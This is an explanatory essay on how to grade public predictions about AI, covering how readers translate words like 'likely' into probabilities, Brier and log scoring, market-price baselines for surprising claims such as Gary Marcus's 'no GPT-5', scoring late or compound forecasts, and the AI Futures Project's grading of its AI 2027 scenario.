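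People attach different numbers to the same probability word, a problem that intelligence analysts have worried about for decades. Sherman Kent, who worked on the US government's National Intelligence Estimates, called it a "semantics problem" in the subtitle of his 1964 article on words of estimative probability. Lehner and colleagues cite a study by Beyth-Marom in which people's numbers for "likely" ran from 30% to 80%. For "possible", which is close in meaning to "may", *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) gives a range of 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

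The average number people assign to a probability word varies less than their individual answers do. In 1990, Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies of 52 such expressions and found that different populations broadly agreed about most of them. "Possible" was the exception, because some people put it near zero and others near 50%. A table of averages can therefore give a fair idea of how a large audience would take "likely", but the average for "possible" may be a number that few readers had in mind.

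Context changes the numbers too. People read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or when its consequences are severe. A grader who takes a number for "could" from studies of everyday events may therefore underestimate the probability readers infer from a claim that AI could cause a catastrophe.

The human averages for opposite words also don't always add up to 100%. Those for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%. Suppose one critic says that scaling is likely to fail and another says that it is unlikely to succeed. They appear to agree, but a grader using the table would give the second critic a probability of success 15 points lower. It is safer to ask readers what probability the whole sentence conveys.

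Language models could do this reading cheaply. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but tended to give higher numbers, averaging 51 for "possible" compared with 37 for people. The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by an average of 4.5 points. Four smaller models had average errors above 25, the error they would have had by answering 50 every time.

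These tests used isolated words, and converting whole forecasts is riskier. Earlier work by Belem and colleagues found that models give an expression a higher number when it accompanies a statement they judge to be true, and that this bias is much larger than in people. A model with information about how 2025 turned out might therefore overestimate the confidence expressed in the forecasts that came true.

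Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, first collected numbers from people for 115 expressions and used them to predict when models' answers were correct, with mixed success. They then fitted a new number for each expression to the models' record of right and wrong answers. Fitting makes sense for spotting a model's mistakes, but not for grading pundits. If a pundit's "certainly" came true 60% of the time, fitting would redefine the word as 60% and hide the overconfidence.

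### The Inferred Probability Method

Lehner, Michelson, Adelman and Goodman developed their method for political forecasts. It uses inferred probabilities, the numbers that readers judge a forecaster's words to imply.

1. The researchers list every event that a document forecasts without conditions. They keep the original wording, even if it is vague.
2. Several readers study the document and write down the probability it implies for each event, setting aside their own beliefs. They can decline to answer. The researchers average the numbers.
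3. Other people, called raters, investigate whether each event happened. They haven't seen the document or the readers' numbers, and don't know whether the document predicted the event. They answer on a five-point scale from true to false, with "I don't know" in the middle.
4. The researchers score the averages as if the forecasters had supplied them.

One of the documents, a 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq, stated without hedging that Syria "continues to provide safe haven" for exiled Iraqi Baathists. Three readers gave this 0.90, 0.95 and 0.70, an average of 0.85. Both raters judged it true, so the error was 0.15. The estimate also said that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence". Two readers gave that 0.80 and 0.85, and the third declined to answer. One rater judged the forecast false and the other didn't know, so it was counted as false, with an error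 of 0.83. The readers assigned only slightly more confidence to the unhedged statement than to the hedged one, which suggests that a grader shouldn't automatically treat an unhedged "will" as certainty.

Lehner and colleagues applied the method to 237 forecasts from 14 documents: nine from Stratfor, a private intelligence company, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and two National Intelligence Estimates. Three main readers covered all 14 documents, and three more read the two National Intelligence Estimates. The main readers agreed fairly well, scoring 0.70 on a measure where 1 means identical answers, although one reader's probabilities averaged 0.71 and another's 0.62. The raters were able to judge whether 187 of the forecasts came true, and found that 115 did. When two raters both reached a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time.

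To compute calibration, the researchers grouped the forecasts by inferred probability, rounded to the nearest tenth, and compared each group's probability with the share of its events that happened. Of the 51 forecasts in the 0.9 group, 41 came true (80%). Overall, the average gap between the inferred probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.11, compared with roughly 0.15 in Philip Tetlock's studies, where political experts supplied their own numbers. The questions were different, but turning words into numbers evidently didn't severely distort the forecasts.

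The documents look worse on average error, which is the average gap between the probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Their average error was 0.356, while saying 50% every time would give 0.5. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to the choice of topics. Analysts tend to write about hard questions and about things they expect to happen, so most of their forecasts fall in a narrow range. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always said 75% would have an average error of 0.375. Published AI predictions probably have the same problem, since few people bother to predict the obvious.

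Hindsight bias could also distort the readers' numbers. To check, the researchers compared 11 documents that readers saw years later with three that they saw at the start of the forecast period. Calibration was about the same, and the early readings better separated events that happened from those that didn't. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the early group was small and contained different forecasts. Of the 23 events in the early group that didn't happen, 14 came from a single document on Sudan, and readers gave those 14 an average of 0.075.

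### Analysts' reports against a prediction market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, used inferred probabilities to compare US intelligence reports with a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where analysts traded points on what would happen. They drew 99 questions from 41 reports. Five experienced analysts divided the questions, with one to four assigned to each. For each question, an analyst gave their own forecast, read the report, and then gave the probability the report implied.

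The market was more accurate, with an average error of 0.302 against 0.416 for the reports. Newer information did not seem to fully explain its lead, which was smaller on questions that reached the market long after the report came out. When readers allowed for recent events, the reports' error was still 0.394. The reports were also badly calibrated. Of the 24 events to which readers inferred the reports gave a probability of around 70%, only eight happened.

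But the readers often disagreed about what the reports meant. At least two people read the report for 83 of the questions, and on 22 of those their numbers differed by 0.5 or more. Stastny and Lehner regard such wide disagreement as evidence that a report made no meaningful forecast.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, argued that the study's results mostly reflected the readers who inferred probabilities from the reports. The readers' own forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with the probabilities they inferred, which suggested that they had read their opinions into the reports. Their initial forecasts were about as accurate as the market (Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188, respectively), but the inferred probabilities were less accurate (0.252).

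Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, answered that some correlation is inevitable. For example, someone who guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a forecast from a website will produce two similar lists, because both follow the seasons. To allow for this, they compared each reader's inferred probabilities with other readers' personal forecasts. The average correlation was 0.26 between readers and 0.43 within the same reader. From this they estimated, very roughly, that bias accounted for 12% of the variation. That answers the first criticism reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why the readers matched the market when they forecast alone. The study is therefore weak evidence that the market's lead came from pooling many people's judgements.

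Anyone grading AI predictions should use more readers and publish how much their estimates differed. The score also depends on whether the grader averages the readers' probabilities before scoring or averages their scores afterward. Suppose two readers put "likely" at 0.3 and 0.8, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.265. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.55 and a Brier score of 0.2025, which is lower and therefore better. Averaging first always helps the forecaster when readers disagree, so it rewards ambiguous wording. Stastny and Lehner tried both orders and found substantively the same results, but the order could matter more when one forecaster writes much more clearly than another.

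### How much the number matters

In an invented example, the claim is that AI agents will handle most customer-service calls by the end of next year, and readers could fairly put its probability at 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99.

| Inferred probability | Brier if true | Brier if false | Log if true | Log if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
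| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

Translating an emphatic claim as 0.99 instead of 0.9 hardly changes its score if the claim is true, but if the claim is false, it adds 0.17 to the Brier score and doubles the log penalty.

The Brier and log scores can differ on which translation of a word worsens a forecaster's score more. Suppose a forecaster always writes "will" and is right nine times in ten. Her average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 if "will" is read as 0.9, 0.098 if it is read as 0.99, and 0.13 if it is read as 0.7. Her average log score, where higher is better, is −0.33 at 0.9, −0.44 at 0.7 and −0.47 at 0.99, which makes 0.99 the worst reading instead of 0.7. The Brier score is the better choice for translated words because the log score depends heavily on the difference between 0.99 and 0.999, and no reader can reliably tell which of the two "definitely" means.

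Confidence also has to be combined with partial truth. The claim that language models would remain unreliable came true on readings with a total weight of 0.85. If its wording implied 0.9, a grader could treat 0.85 as the outcome, which gives a score of (0.9 − 0.85)² = 0.0025. Or the grader could score each reading separately and take the weighted average:

0.85 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.81 = 0.13

The second method is fairer to people who make precise forecasts. Under the first, a 50% forecast would get a perfect 0 if the claim was vague enough to come out half true, but 0.25 if the claim was precise. The second method gives both forecasts 0.25.

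### Are public claims sincere probabilities?

People who speak in public may be trying to attract investors, warn regulators or sell books. When one of them says that AGI will arrive next year, they may not be 90% confident, or have any definite probability in mind. Proper scoring rules encourage honesty only in forecasters who expect to be scored, and most pundits never agreed to be. It can seem unfair to penalise them for numbers they didn't give.

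Lehner and Stastny, who measured the accuracy of intelligence reports as readers understood them, faced a similar objection. They replied that an analyst who writes "fair chance" may have had no number in mind, and that even if there was one, it isn't clear why a report's accuracy should depend on a number left out of it.

Their 2018 data support this approach, because the readers acted on what they took the reports to mean. When readers revised their own forecasts towards or away from the probability they had inferred, they moved towards it 153 times out of 190. An investor or a minister who hears that AGI will arrive next year may likewise act on the probability they infer, whatever the speaker privately believes.

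This justifies scoring the published claim, but not calling the result a measure of the speaker's beliefs. If the speaker gave a number alongside the claim, the grader should use that. Readers should be free to decline to give a number, as they were in the 2012 study, when a remark is so plainly a joke or a slogan that nobody would take it as a forecast. Writers can check in advance what numbers readers will infer. Lehner and Stastny suggest that analysts test drafts on readers and tighten any wording that misleads them.

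### Scoring a range

Sometimes a grader can only narrow a phrase to a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. Good rules already exist for scoring ranges of quantities. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) describes how the organisers of a COVID-19 forecasting project used one called the interval score. For a range from l to u and an actual value x, the score is the width of the range, u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which x falls outside it, where α is the probability the forecaster gives to x falling outside the range. Lower scores are better. If someone gives an 80% range of 60 to 80 for a model's benchmark result, α is 0.2. The forecast scores 20 if the result is 70, and 20 + 10 × 5 = 70 if the result is 85.

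The interval score doesn't suit a range of probabilities, because an event either happens (1) or doesn't (0), so the outcome can never fall inside a range such as 0.7 to 0.9. Konek cites a 2012 proof by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that no continuous rule giving a single number can be strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. A strictly proper rule always makes a forecaster's true range the uniquely best answer. Konek proposes a different family of penalties but hasn't yet shown that they work for every coherent set of beliefs.

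A grader can avoid the problem by reporting the scores at both ends of the range. For a range of 0.7 to 0.9, the Brier score is between 0.01 and 0.09 if the claim is true, and between 0.49 and 0.81 if it is false. If two forecasters used the same phrase in similar contexts, the grader should compare their scores with both at 0.7 and then with both at 0.9, rather than compare one forecaster's best score with the other's worst.

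## How much more should a specific or surprising claim earn?

A forecaster can build an excellent record by predicting what everyone already expects. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus predicted with high confidence that copyright lawsuits over generative AI would continue throughout the year. Few informed people would have bet against that. A plain hit rate gives this prediction the same credit as his much riskier, low-confidence suggestion that no "GPT-5 level" model would appear in 2025.

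The Brier score has a similar weakness. A forecaster who says 97% about events that happen 97% of the time averages 0.029, while an equally well-calibrated forecaster who says 50% on coin-flip questions averages 0.25. The second forecaster scores far worse only because the questions were harder.

One remedy is to compare the forecaster with the baseline probability. If the forecaster's probability is q and the baseline is p, the relative log score is

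log₂(q/p) if the claim comes true

log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not

A forecaster's credit is their log score minus the baseline's, measured in bits. They earn one bit by giving the actual outcome twice the probability the baseline gave it, and nothing by agreeing with the baseline. Their forecasts don't affect the baseline's score, so they still do best by stating what they believe.

Two of Marcus's predictions for 2024 show how much difference this makes. He gave no numbers, so both values of q and the 0.97 are assumptions.

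| Claim | q | p | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations will persist | 0.99 | 0.97 | +0.03 bits | −1.58 bits |
| No GPT-5 in 2024 | 0.90 | 0.24 | +1.91 bits | −2.93 bits |

A forecaster would need about 65 correct claims like the first to match one correct claim like the second. Padding a list with safe predictions is therefore almost useless. It is also slightly risky, because one failure cancels more than 50 successes.

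Bluffing also lowers a pundit's expected score. A pundit who privately agrees with the 0.24 but announces 0.9 expects to lose about 1.8 bits. But if ten pundits do this on unrelated questions, two or three will probably be right and gain 1.9 bits each. So one spectacular success is weak evidence of skill, especially if the grader heard of the pundit because of it.

### How surprising was "no GPT-5"?

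In January 2024, the forum commenter quoted a market price of 76% for GPT-5 being released before January 2025, which gives the baseline of 0.24 for no release. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?* lists an earlier question with matching wording, which resolved "no". This confirms that the question existed, but not that its price was 76%. People mostly bet play money on Manifold.

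Other forecasts from around that time make the price believable. On Metaculus' *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023), which closed at the end of 2023, the median date was 25 August 2024 and the upper quartile was 10 February 2025. Interpolating between them gives about a 69% chance of an announcement before 2025. (The question was conditional on a deepfake attempt making major news, which shouldn't matter much.)

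Marcus posted his prediction on 10 March 2024, so the ideal baseline is the price just before that. These figures don't include a March price, but they suggest a range for it.

| When | Chance of GPT-5 in 2024 | Credit for "no GPT-5" at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023, Manifold | 62% | 1.24 bits |
| End of 2023, Metaculus (interpolated) | 69% | 1.54 bits |
| January 2024, the commenter's price | 76% | 1.91 bits |
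| May 2024, from a median date of December | About 50% | 0.85 bits |
| September 2024, Manifold | 23% | 0.23 bits |

If the chance fell steadily from January to May, it was about 64% on 10 March, and the claim was worth about 1.3 bits, though this is a guess because prices can jump. OpenAI was encouraging high hopes that month. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised an "amazing model" in 2024 but had not decided on its name. The September figure comes from Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called* GPT-5, and by then the same claim would have earned very little.

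A baseline also has to match the wording. Marcus's tweet predicted "no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5", which is easier to satisfy than "no GPT-5" alone. If people thought a GPT-5 released that year had a 30% chance of disappointing them, the baseline rises from 0.24 to 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.3 = 0.47, and the credit for a correct forecast falls from 1.91 bits to 0.94.

Smaller differences in wording may not matter. Kalshi asked whether GPT-5 would be revealed in 2024, and Polymarket asked whether it would go unreleased. Traders on Manifold's *Is there a Kalshi/Polymarket arbitrage regarding the GPT-5 release?* gave a 96% chance that the two questions would resolve consistently.

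Making a claim more precise doesn't necessarily make it more surprising. One commenter on Habryka's critique suggested that Marcus could have predicted that no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 through larger-scale pretraining as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The commenter thought this would have been fairly clearly correct, but also uncontroversial among the people they knew. Marcus's prediction would have counted as a clear hit but earned hardly any bits against that group's baseline.

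### Narrow misses and broad hits

The relative log score needs a probability for a yes-or-no claim. Forecasts of quantities, such as a benchmark result, raise the related problem of how to treat a narrow range that just misses. In 1990 the psychologist Paul Meehl proposed a corroboration index for scientific theories that rewards both closeness and risk. If S is the whole range of values that seemed possible beforehand, I is the width of the range the theory allows and D is the distance from that range to the actual result, the index is

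(1 − D/S) × (1 − I/S)

The first factor measures closeness, and the second is the share of possible results that the theory ruled out. Meehl complained that psychologists tested theories that predicted little more than the direction of a difference, which a bad theory can easily get right. He compared this to predicting that it will rain some time in April.

Suppose a model scores 85 on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 100, and three people had each forecast a range. The table also includes the interval score from the previous section (lower is better), assuming each person was 80% confident in their range.

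| Forecast | Meehl's index | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 80 | 0.76 | 70 |
| 0 to 90 | 0.10 | 90 |
| 20 to 22 | 0.36 | 632 |

Both measures score the narrow miss above the broad hit, which seems right. But Meehl's index also gives a higher score to the forecast of 20 to 22, which missed badly, than to a range that contained the answer. Anyone can exploit this by always naming the midpoint of the scale, which guarantees a score of at least 0.5. The index suits scientific theories that imply a particular prediction, but it's a poor way to score pundits, who can pick any number they like.

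Meehl's formula also depends on S, the range of possible values. A percentage has natural limits, but a company's revenue or the arrival date of AGI does not, so a grader who chooses a very wide S can make almost any forecast look risky. Even on a percentage scale, the formula treats every value as equally likely. If everyone expected a result between 80 and 90, ruling out everything below 50 was not risky. The baseline probability accounts for those expectations.

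People who hear forecasts also like narrow ranges that just miss the answer. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked participants to rank estimates and found that their preferences fitted a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In one case, the researchers offered two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, 140–150 and 50–300, and told participants that the answer was 159. About 90% preferred the first estimate, though only the second was correct.

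People who produce estimates seem to make the same trade. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, put 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of 43 or 44 people. One group chose among scales of different coarseness, one gave ranges they were 95% sure of, and one gave a best guess with a margin of error. Their ranges contained the truth 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively. In the group asked to be 95% sure, the median person would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to be right 95% of the time. Students in class demonstrations often objected that such wide ranges would be worthless.

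The ranges were still informative. Yaniv and Foster divided each error (the distance from the truth to the middle of the range) by the width of the range. The typical ratio was close to 1 in all three groups, and people who gave wider ranges made larger errors. They suggest treating a range as a sign of how far off the speaker is likely to be, rather than as a promise that the truth lies inside it. By that reading, a pundit's prediction of "AGI in 2027 or 2028" suggests an error of a year or two.

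They also point out that forecasters get credit for being informative immediately, but get credit for accuracy only later, if at all. That gives public forecasters a reason to sound more precise than they should. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people often gave answers they had little confidence in to be informative, particularly when they knew little, and that a "don't know" option could prevent this, though pundits rarely use that option. A grader therefore shouldn't take precision as a sign of knowledge, and a grader who awards credit by feel will probably give too much for precision.

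### Where baselines come from

A market price is the most convenient baseline, and sometimes there is a market on the loosely worded claim itself. A September 2025 copy of *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists prices for several forecasts. Traders gave a 90% chance to his claim that specialised models would still beat general chatbots in many domains, and 37% to his claim that profit margins for large language models would be slim. If Marcus is 90% sure of both and both come true, he scores 0 bits for the first and 1.28 bits for the second.

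Those prices, though, depend on traders' guesses about both what profit margins will be and what the market's creator will count as "slim". A low price may mean that traders expect large profits or a strict grader. The market is also small and uses play money, so a few people could move its prices.

Surveys can provide baselines for questions that no market covers, if those questions were asked before the event. Marcus pointed his readers to AI Digest's survey about 2025, which included questions on benchmarks and company revenues. Such surveys usually cover figures that are easy to check, so they rarely provide a baseline for predictions that use words like "haunt".

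Base rates (past frequencies) are available even when nobody recorded an opinion, but they can differ sharply from market prices. The gaps between the first four GPT models were about 8, 15 and 34 months. A repeat of the last gap would have put GPT-5 at the end of 2025, and continued doubling would have put it in 2029. On those figures, "no GPT-5 in 2024" looks perhaps 90% likely. A forecaster who said 0.9 would earn nothing against that base rate, but 1.91 bits against the January market price. OpenAI announced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, so the simple extrapolation was more accurate than the market.

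The market is still the right baseline, because the purpose is to measure how much a claim differed from what informed people believed. Someone who ignores the excitement and counts months tells them something useful. But the base rate shows that Marcus didn't need special insight into neural networks to get this prediction right.

With little effort, a grader could use a language model whose training data end before the event to estimate a baseline for almost any sentence, including a separate one for each reading. But companies continue to adjust models after the main training, and information about the outcome may leak in then, so a grader should first test the model for leaks by asking about well-known events from the same period. Models also tend to attach higher numbers to statements they rate as true, as Belem and colleagues found. Using several models and several wordings of the question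 would at least show how unstable the estimates are.

When no baseline exists, the grader can estimate one from what people said at the time. Defaulting to 50% would bring back the original problem, because "hallucinations will persist" would then earn 0.99 bits instead of 0.03. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025", according to Nieman Lab. One executive's opinion doesn't establish a consensus, but it makes 0.97 look a little high. At 0.9 the claim earns 0.14 bits, and at 0.8 it earns 0.31. The grader can report that range, and the claim earns little credit anywhere in it.

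A grader needs a baseline to compare people who made different claims, but not to compare two people on the same claim. Suppose Suleyman's words implied a 10% chance that hallucinations would persist, and Marcus gave 99%. If hallucinations persist, Marcus finishes log₂(0.99/0.10) = 3.3 bits ahead. The baseline doesn't affect this gap because subtracting one score from the other cancels it.

### Splitting compound predictions

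Many predictions contain several claims. Marcus, in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*, forecast that the model would still be "a bull in a china shop, reckless and hard to control". In the same prediction he said that it would make many stupid errors, that these would be hard to predict, that it would often do what users wanted, and that they would struggle to know in advance when it would. A grader could count one claim or five. (Ray Kurzweil, the inventor, often worded his predictions in a similar way.)

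If a prediction has five independent parts, the forecaster might give each a probability of 0.9 when the baseline probability of each is 0.8. The probability that all five come true is then 0.9⁵ = 0.59 for the forecaster and 0.8⁵ = 0.33 for the baseline.

| Parts that come true | Score as one claim | Score as five claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.85 | +0.85 |
| 4 | −0.72 | −0.32 |
| 3 | −0.72 | −1.49 |
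| 0 | −0.72 | −5.00 |

Marking a five-part prediction false as a whole gives the same score to someone who got four parts right and someone who got none. Scoring each part separately fixes this, but the person with four correct parts still gets a slightly negative score, because the baseline also implied that about four of the five would come true.

A hit rate changes much more. If a forecaster got five of nine other predictions right, counting this one as a single failure gives 5 out of 10, or 50%. Splitting it gives 9 out of 14, or 64%. Whoever decides how to divide the predictions can therefore change the hit rate by 14 percentage points without changing any judgement about the facts.

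The calculation for five claims works only if the parts are independent, and Marcus's aren't. His claims that errors are hard to predict and that successes are hard to anticipate are almost the same. If all five parts restated one claim, they would be worth 0.17 bits together, and scoring them separately would multiply that by five. The grader can merge near-copies, or score each part by its probability given the parts already scored. Under the second method, a restatement adds nothing because it is already certain.

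Someone also has to decide whether the forecaster's confidence applied to the whole sentence or to each part. If "will" meant 0.9 for the whole sentence, each independent part needed a probability of about 0.98, and the claim loses 2.75 bits instead of 0.72 when one part fails. Readers could give a probability for the whole and for each part, and a large mismatch would show that the sentence did not express a consistent forecast.

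Long scenarios are an extreme case. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes the arrival of superhuman AI month by month. One of its writers, Eli Lifland, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific story is valuable even when each detail is improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the scenario assigns to its AIs. He also noted that choosing the most likely event for each month makes a story too calm. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening in any month, the most likely version of each month leaves it out, yet the chance of at least one such event in two years is 52%.

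It would be unfair to score such details as if the writers had given them a probability of 0.9, because they expressed less confidence than that. A detail given a probability of 0.15, against an invented baseline of 0.05, earns 1.58 bits if it comes true and loses only 0.16 if it doesn't. Writers who give specific guesses modest probabilities can therefore be wrong about most of them and still earn a positive total score.

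### Whose surprise counts?

The main objection to surprise weighting is that the forecaster may have influenced the baseline. If a critic argues for months that GPT-5 isn't coming and bettors come to agree, the market price will already reflect that argument, and repeating the claim will earn almost no credit. Forecasters who are wrong can also benefit from their influence. When a famous executive announces that AGI is a year away, some listeners will raise their estimates, which makes the executive's forecast look less extreme and reduces the penalty when it fails.

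Taking the baseline from just before the forecaster first made the claim removes most of this effect. Later repetitions count as the same forecast unless the forecaster changes the confidence or the date. This method doesn't help much with people who, like Marcus, have held one view for decades, because no market existed before they first stated it. Comparing people on the same claims is safer in those cases, because the baseline cancels out.

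A small community can also be badly wrong, and then anyone who disagrees with it earns a lot of credit for common sense. The credit depends, too, on which community is used for comparison. Marcus says his forecast of 7–10 GPT-4-level models seemed high at the time, but another commenter recalled that by mid-2023 many people around Habryka expected dozens, based on estimates of computing power and of how many chips Nvidia would make.

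Suppose Marcus had given an 80% probability to "seven or more", which would have been correct. If his own circle gave it 20%, he earns 2 bits relative to them. If the people who had studied chip production gave it 90%, he loses 0.17 bits relative to them for being less sure than they were. Both scores are accurate. The first shows that he knew more than the people around him, and the second shows that others already knew it.

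The grader should therefore name the community used as the baseline and, where possible, use both a broad one, such as the public or the business press, and a specialised one, such as forecasters who follow AI closely. The specialised baseline is better for judging expertise, because a predictor can match what well-informed people already think just by reading. The choice of baseline can even change the sign of a score. On its GPT-5 question, Metaculus scored the community's combined forecast at +14.7 against individual forecasters and −3.1 against a fixed chance baseline.

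## How should wrong dates and claims of "never" be scored?

Forecasters who miss a deadline often say they got everything right except the date. The psychologist Philip Tetlock heard this many times while collecting predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, beginning in the 1980s. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes how some said they were just "off on timing" and the event was still coming, while others said it had almost happened. Experts who had expected communist hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union could point to the coup attempt of August 1991, and anyone who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point.

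Tetlock tested the effect of giving credit for such defences, using fuzzy-set adjustments, named after a branch of mathematics in which something can partly belong to a category. An event that didn't happen normally counts as 0, but Tetlock could give it a value between 0 and 1 if the expert had a plausible defence. Suppose an expert gave an event an 80% chance and it didn't happen. The Brier score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If the grader accepts that the event nearly happened and sets the outcome at 0.3, the score improves to (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25.

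The adjustments most helped the experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explain a great deal with one big idea. Hedgehogs made more extreme mistakes and defended them more often. The adjustments moved their scores closer to those of the foxes, who draw on many ideas, but hedgehogs' scores generally stayed worse.

A grader who accepts that something almost happened should apply the revised outcome to everyone who forecast it. Someone who gave Quebec's departure a 10% chance scores 0.01 if the outcome is recorded as 0, but 0.04 if it is recorded as 0.3. That person probably won't point out that they were nearly wrong, so a grader who adjusts only after a complaint will favour those whose forecasts were wrong.

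Unlike "it almost happened", the timing defence can be settled by waiting. An expert who says the event is merely late has made a new forecast, so the grader should ask for a new date and level of confidence and score the new forecast separately. Without a new date, the expert can keep saying the event is late indefinitely.

### Three rules for late events

The simplest rule to apply gives no credit to a prediction that comes true after its deadline. The State of AI Report uses this rule, although its writers think most of their misses were about timing. The rule treats a late event the same as one that never happens, and it rewards people for naming distant deadlines.

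A second rule reduces credit for each year of delay, for example by half. A prediction that came true two years late would then earn 0.25. The rate is a convention, and one rate won't suit every forecast, because being a year late is a larger error in a two-year forecast than in a twenty-year one.

The third rule scores the whole distribution of dates. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gave to the event happening by date x, and let H(x) be 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

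CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

The continuous ranked probability score is the Brier score for the question "will it have happened by x?", added up over every possible x. It is measured in years, and lower is better. For a forecaster who names a single date with certainty, it equals the number of years by which the date was wrong. Like the ordinary Brier score, it is proper.

Suppose three people forecast at the start of 2025 when an AI system will first pass an agreed test. Each gives a range of dates and treats every moment in it as equally likely. A system first passes at the end of 2027.

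| Forecaster | Range | No credit after the deadline | Half lost per year of delay | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2025 to 2026 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| Ben | 2025 to 2034 | 1 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Cara | 2033 to 2036 | 1 | 1 | 6.33 |

Ann's CRPS increases by 0.67 over 2025 and 2026, as her probability that the event has already happened rises steadily from 0 to 1 while nothing happens. It increases by another 1 over 2027, when she is certain that the event has already happened.

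Both simple rules give Cara full marks because the event came before her deadline, even though her range started five years too late. Only the CRPS penalises her for the late start. It also puts Ben slightly ahead of Ann because he allowed for a later date. If the system had passed at the end of 2030 instead, Ann's score would be 4.67, Cara's 3.33 and Ben's 0.93.

A grader can also use the CRPS before the event happens, by adding up the penalty so far. If no system had passed by the end of 2027, Ann would have a penalty of 1.67, Ben 0.09 and Cara zero. Ann's penalty would then grow by one for every further year without a pass.

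Pundits rarely give a probability distribution over dates. To estimate one, a grader can ask several readers for the earliest and latest dates a statement implies, much as Lehner and colleagues asked readers for probabilities, but the score will depend partly on how the grader spreads probability between those dates.

### The double penalty

Meteorologists have a similar problem when a forecast gets the place wrong. Suppose a forecast puts a thunderstorm over one town and it breaks over the next. If a grader divides the map into small squares and checks each one, the forecast is wrong twice, with a false alarm in the first town and a miss in the second. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast of dry weather everywhere would be wrong only once, so a detailed weather model can look worse than a crude one that never produces storms.

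The same thing happens when a grader turns an AI forecast into a separate question for each year. If someone was certain that a milestone would come in 2027 and it comes in 2028, their squared errors add up to 2. Someone who was certain that it wouldn't come in any of those years gets a total of 1.

Neighbourhood methods correct this by comparing areas instead of single squares. One of the best known is the fractions skill score, which Nigel Roberts and Humphrey Lean published in 2008. It takes a window around each square and compares f, the share of the window where the forecast had rain, with o, the share where rain fell:

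score = 1 − Σ(f − o)² / (Σf² + Σo²)

A perfect forecast gets 1. The same method works for dates if years replace squares. With three-year windows, a forecast for 2027 fills a third of each of the windows centred on 2026, 2027 and 2028. An event in 2028 fills a third of each of those centred on 2027, 2028 and 2029. The forecast and the event match in the windows centred on 2027 and 2028, and the score is 1 − (2/9)/(6/9) = 0.67.

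A forecast that is d years off scores 1 − d/n with windows of n years, if d is at most n. An error of one year scores 0 with one-year windows, 0.5 with two-year windows and 0.8 with five-year windows. A prediction that the milestone would never come scores 0 whatever the window, so the method distinguishes it from a date that is off by less than n years.

The grader still has to choose the window, and a wide one can give large errors high scores. With a 20-year window, someone who was five years off scores 0.75. Publishing scores for several windows is better than picking one after seeing the results. The CRPS avoids the double penalty without a window, because its penalty for a single wrong date is only the time between that date and the event.

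### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, by estimating how fast events were moving compared with the story, rather than marking each dated prediction right or wrong. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calls this the pace of progress. A pace multiplier of 1 means reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast.

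For a measure that rises steadily in the scenario, the multiplier is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain over the same period. In the scenario, scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so the multiplier is about 0.19.

The multiplier can also compare how long a change was predicted to take with how long it took. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and $500 billion in October. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June. The rise was therefore predicted to take two or three months but took about six, so the pace was between a third and a half of the predicted pace. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, later gave the figure as 44%.

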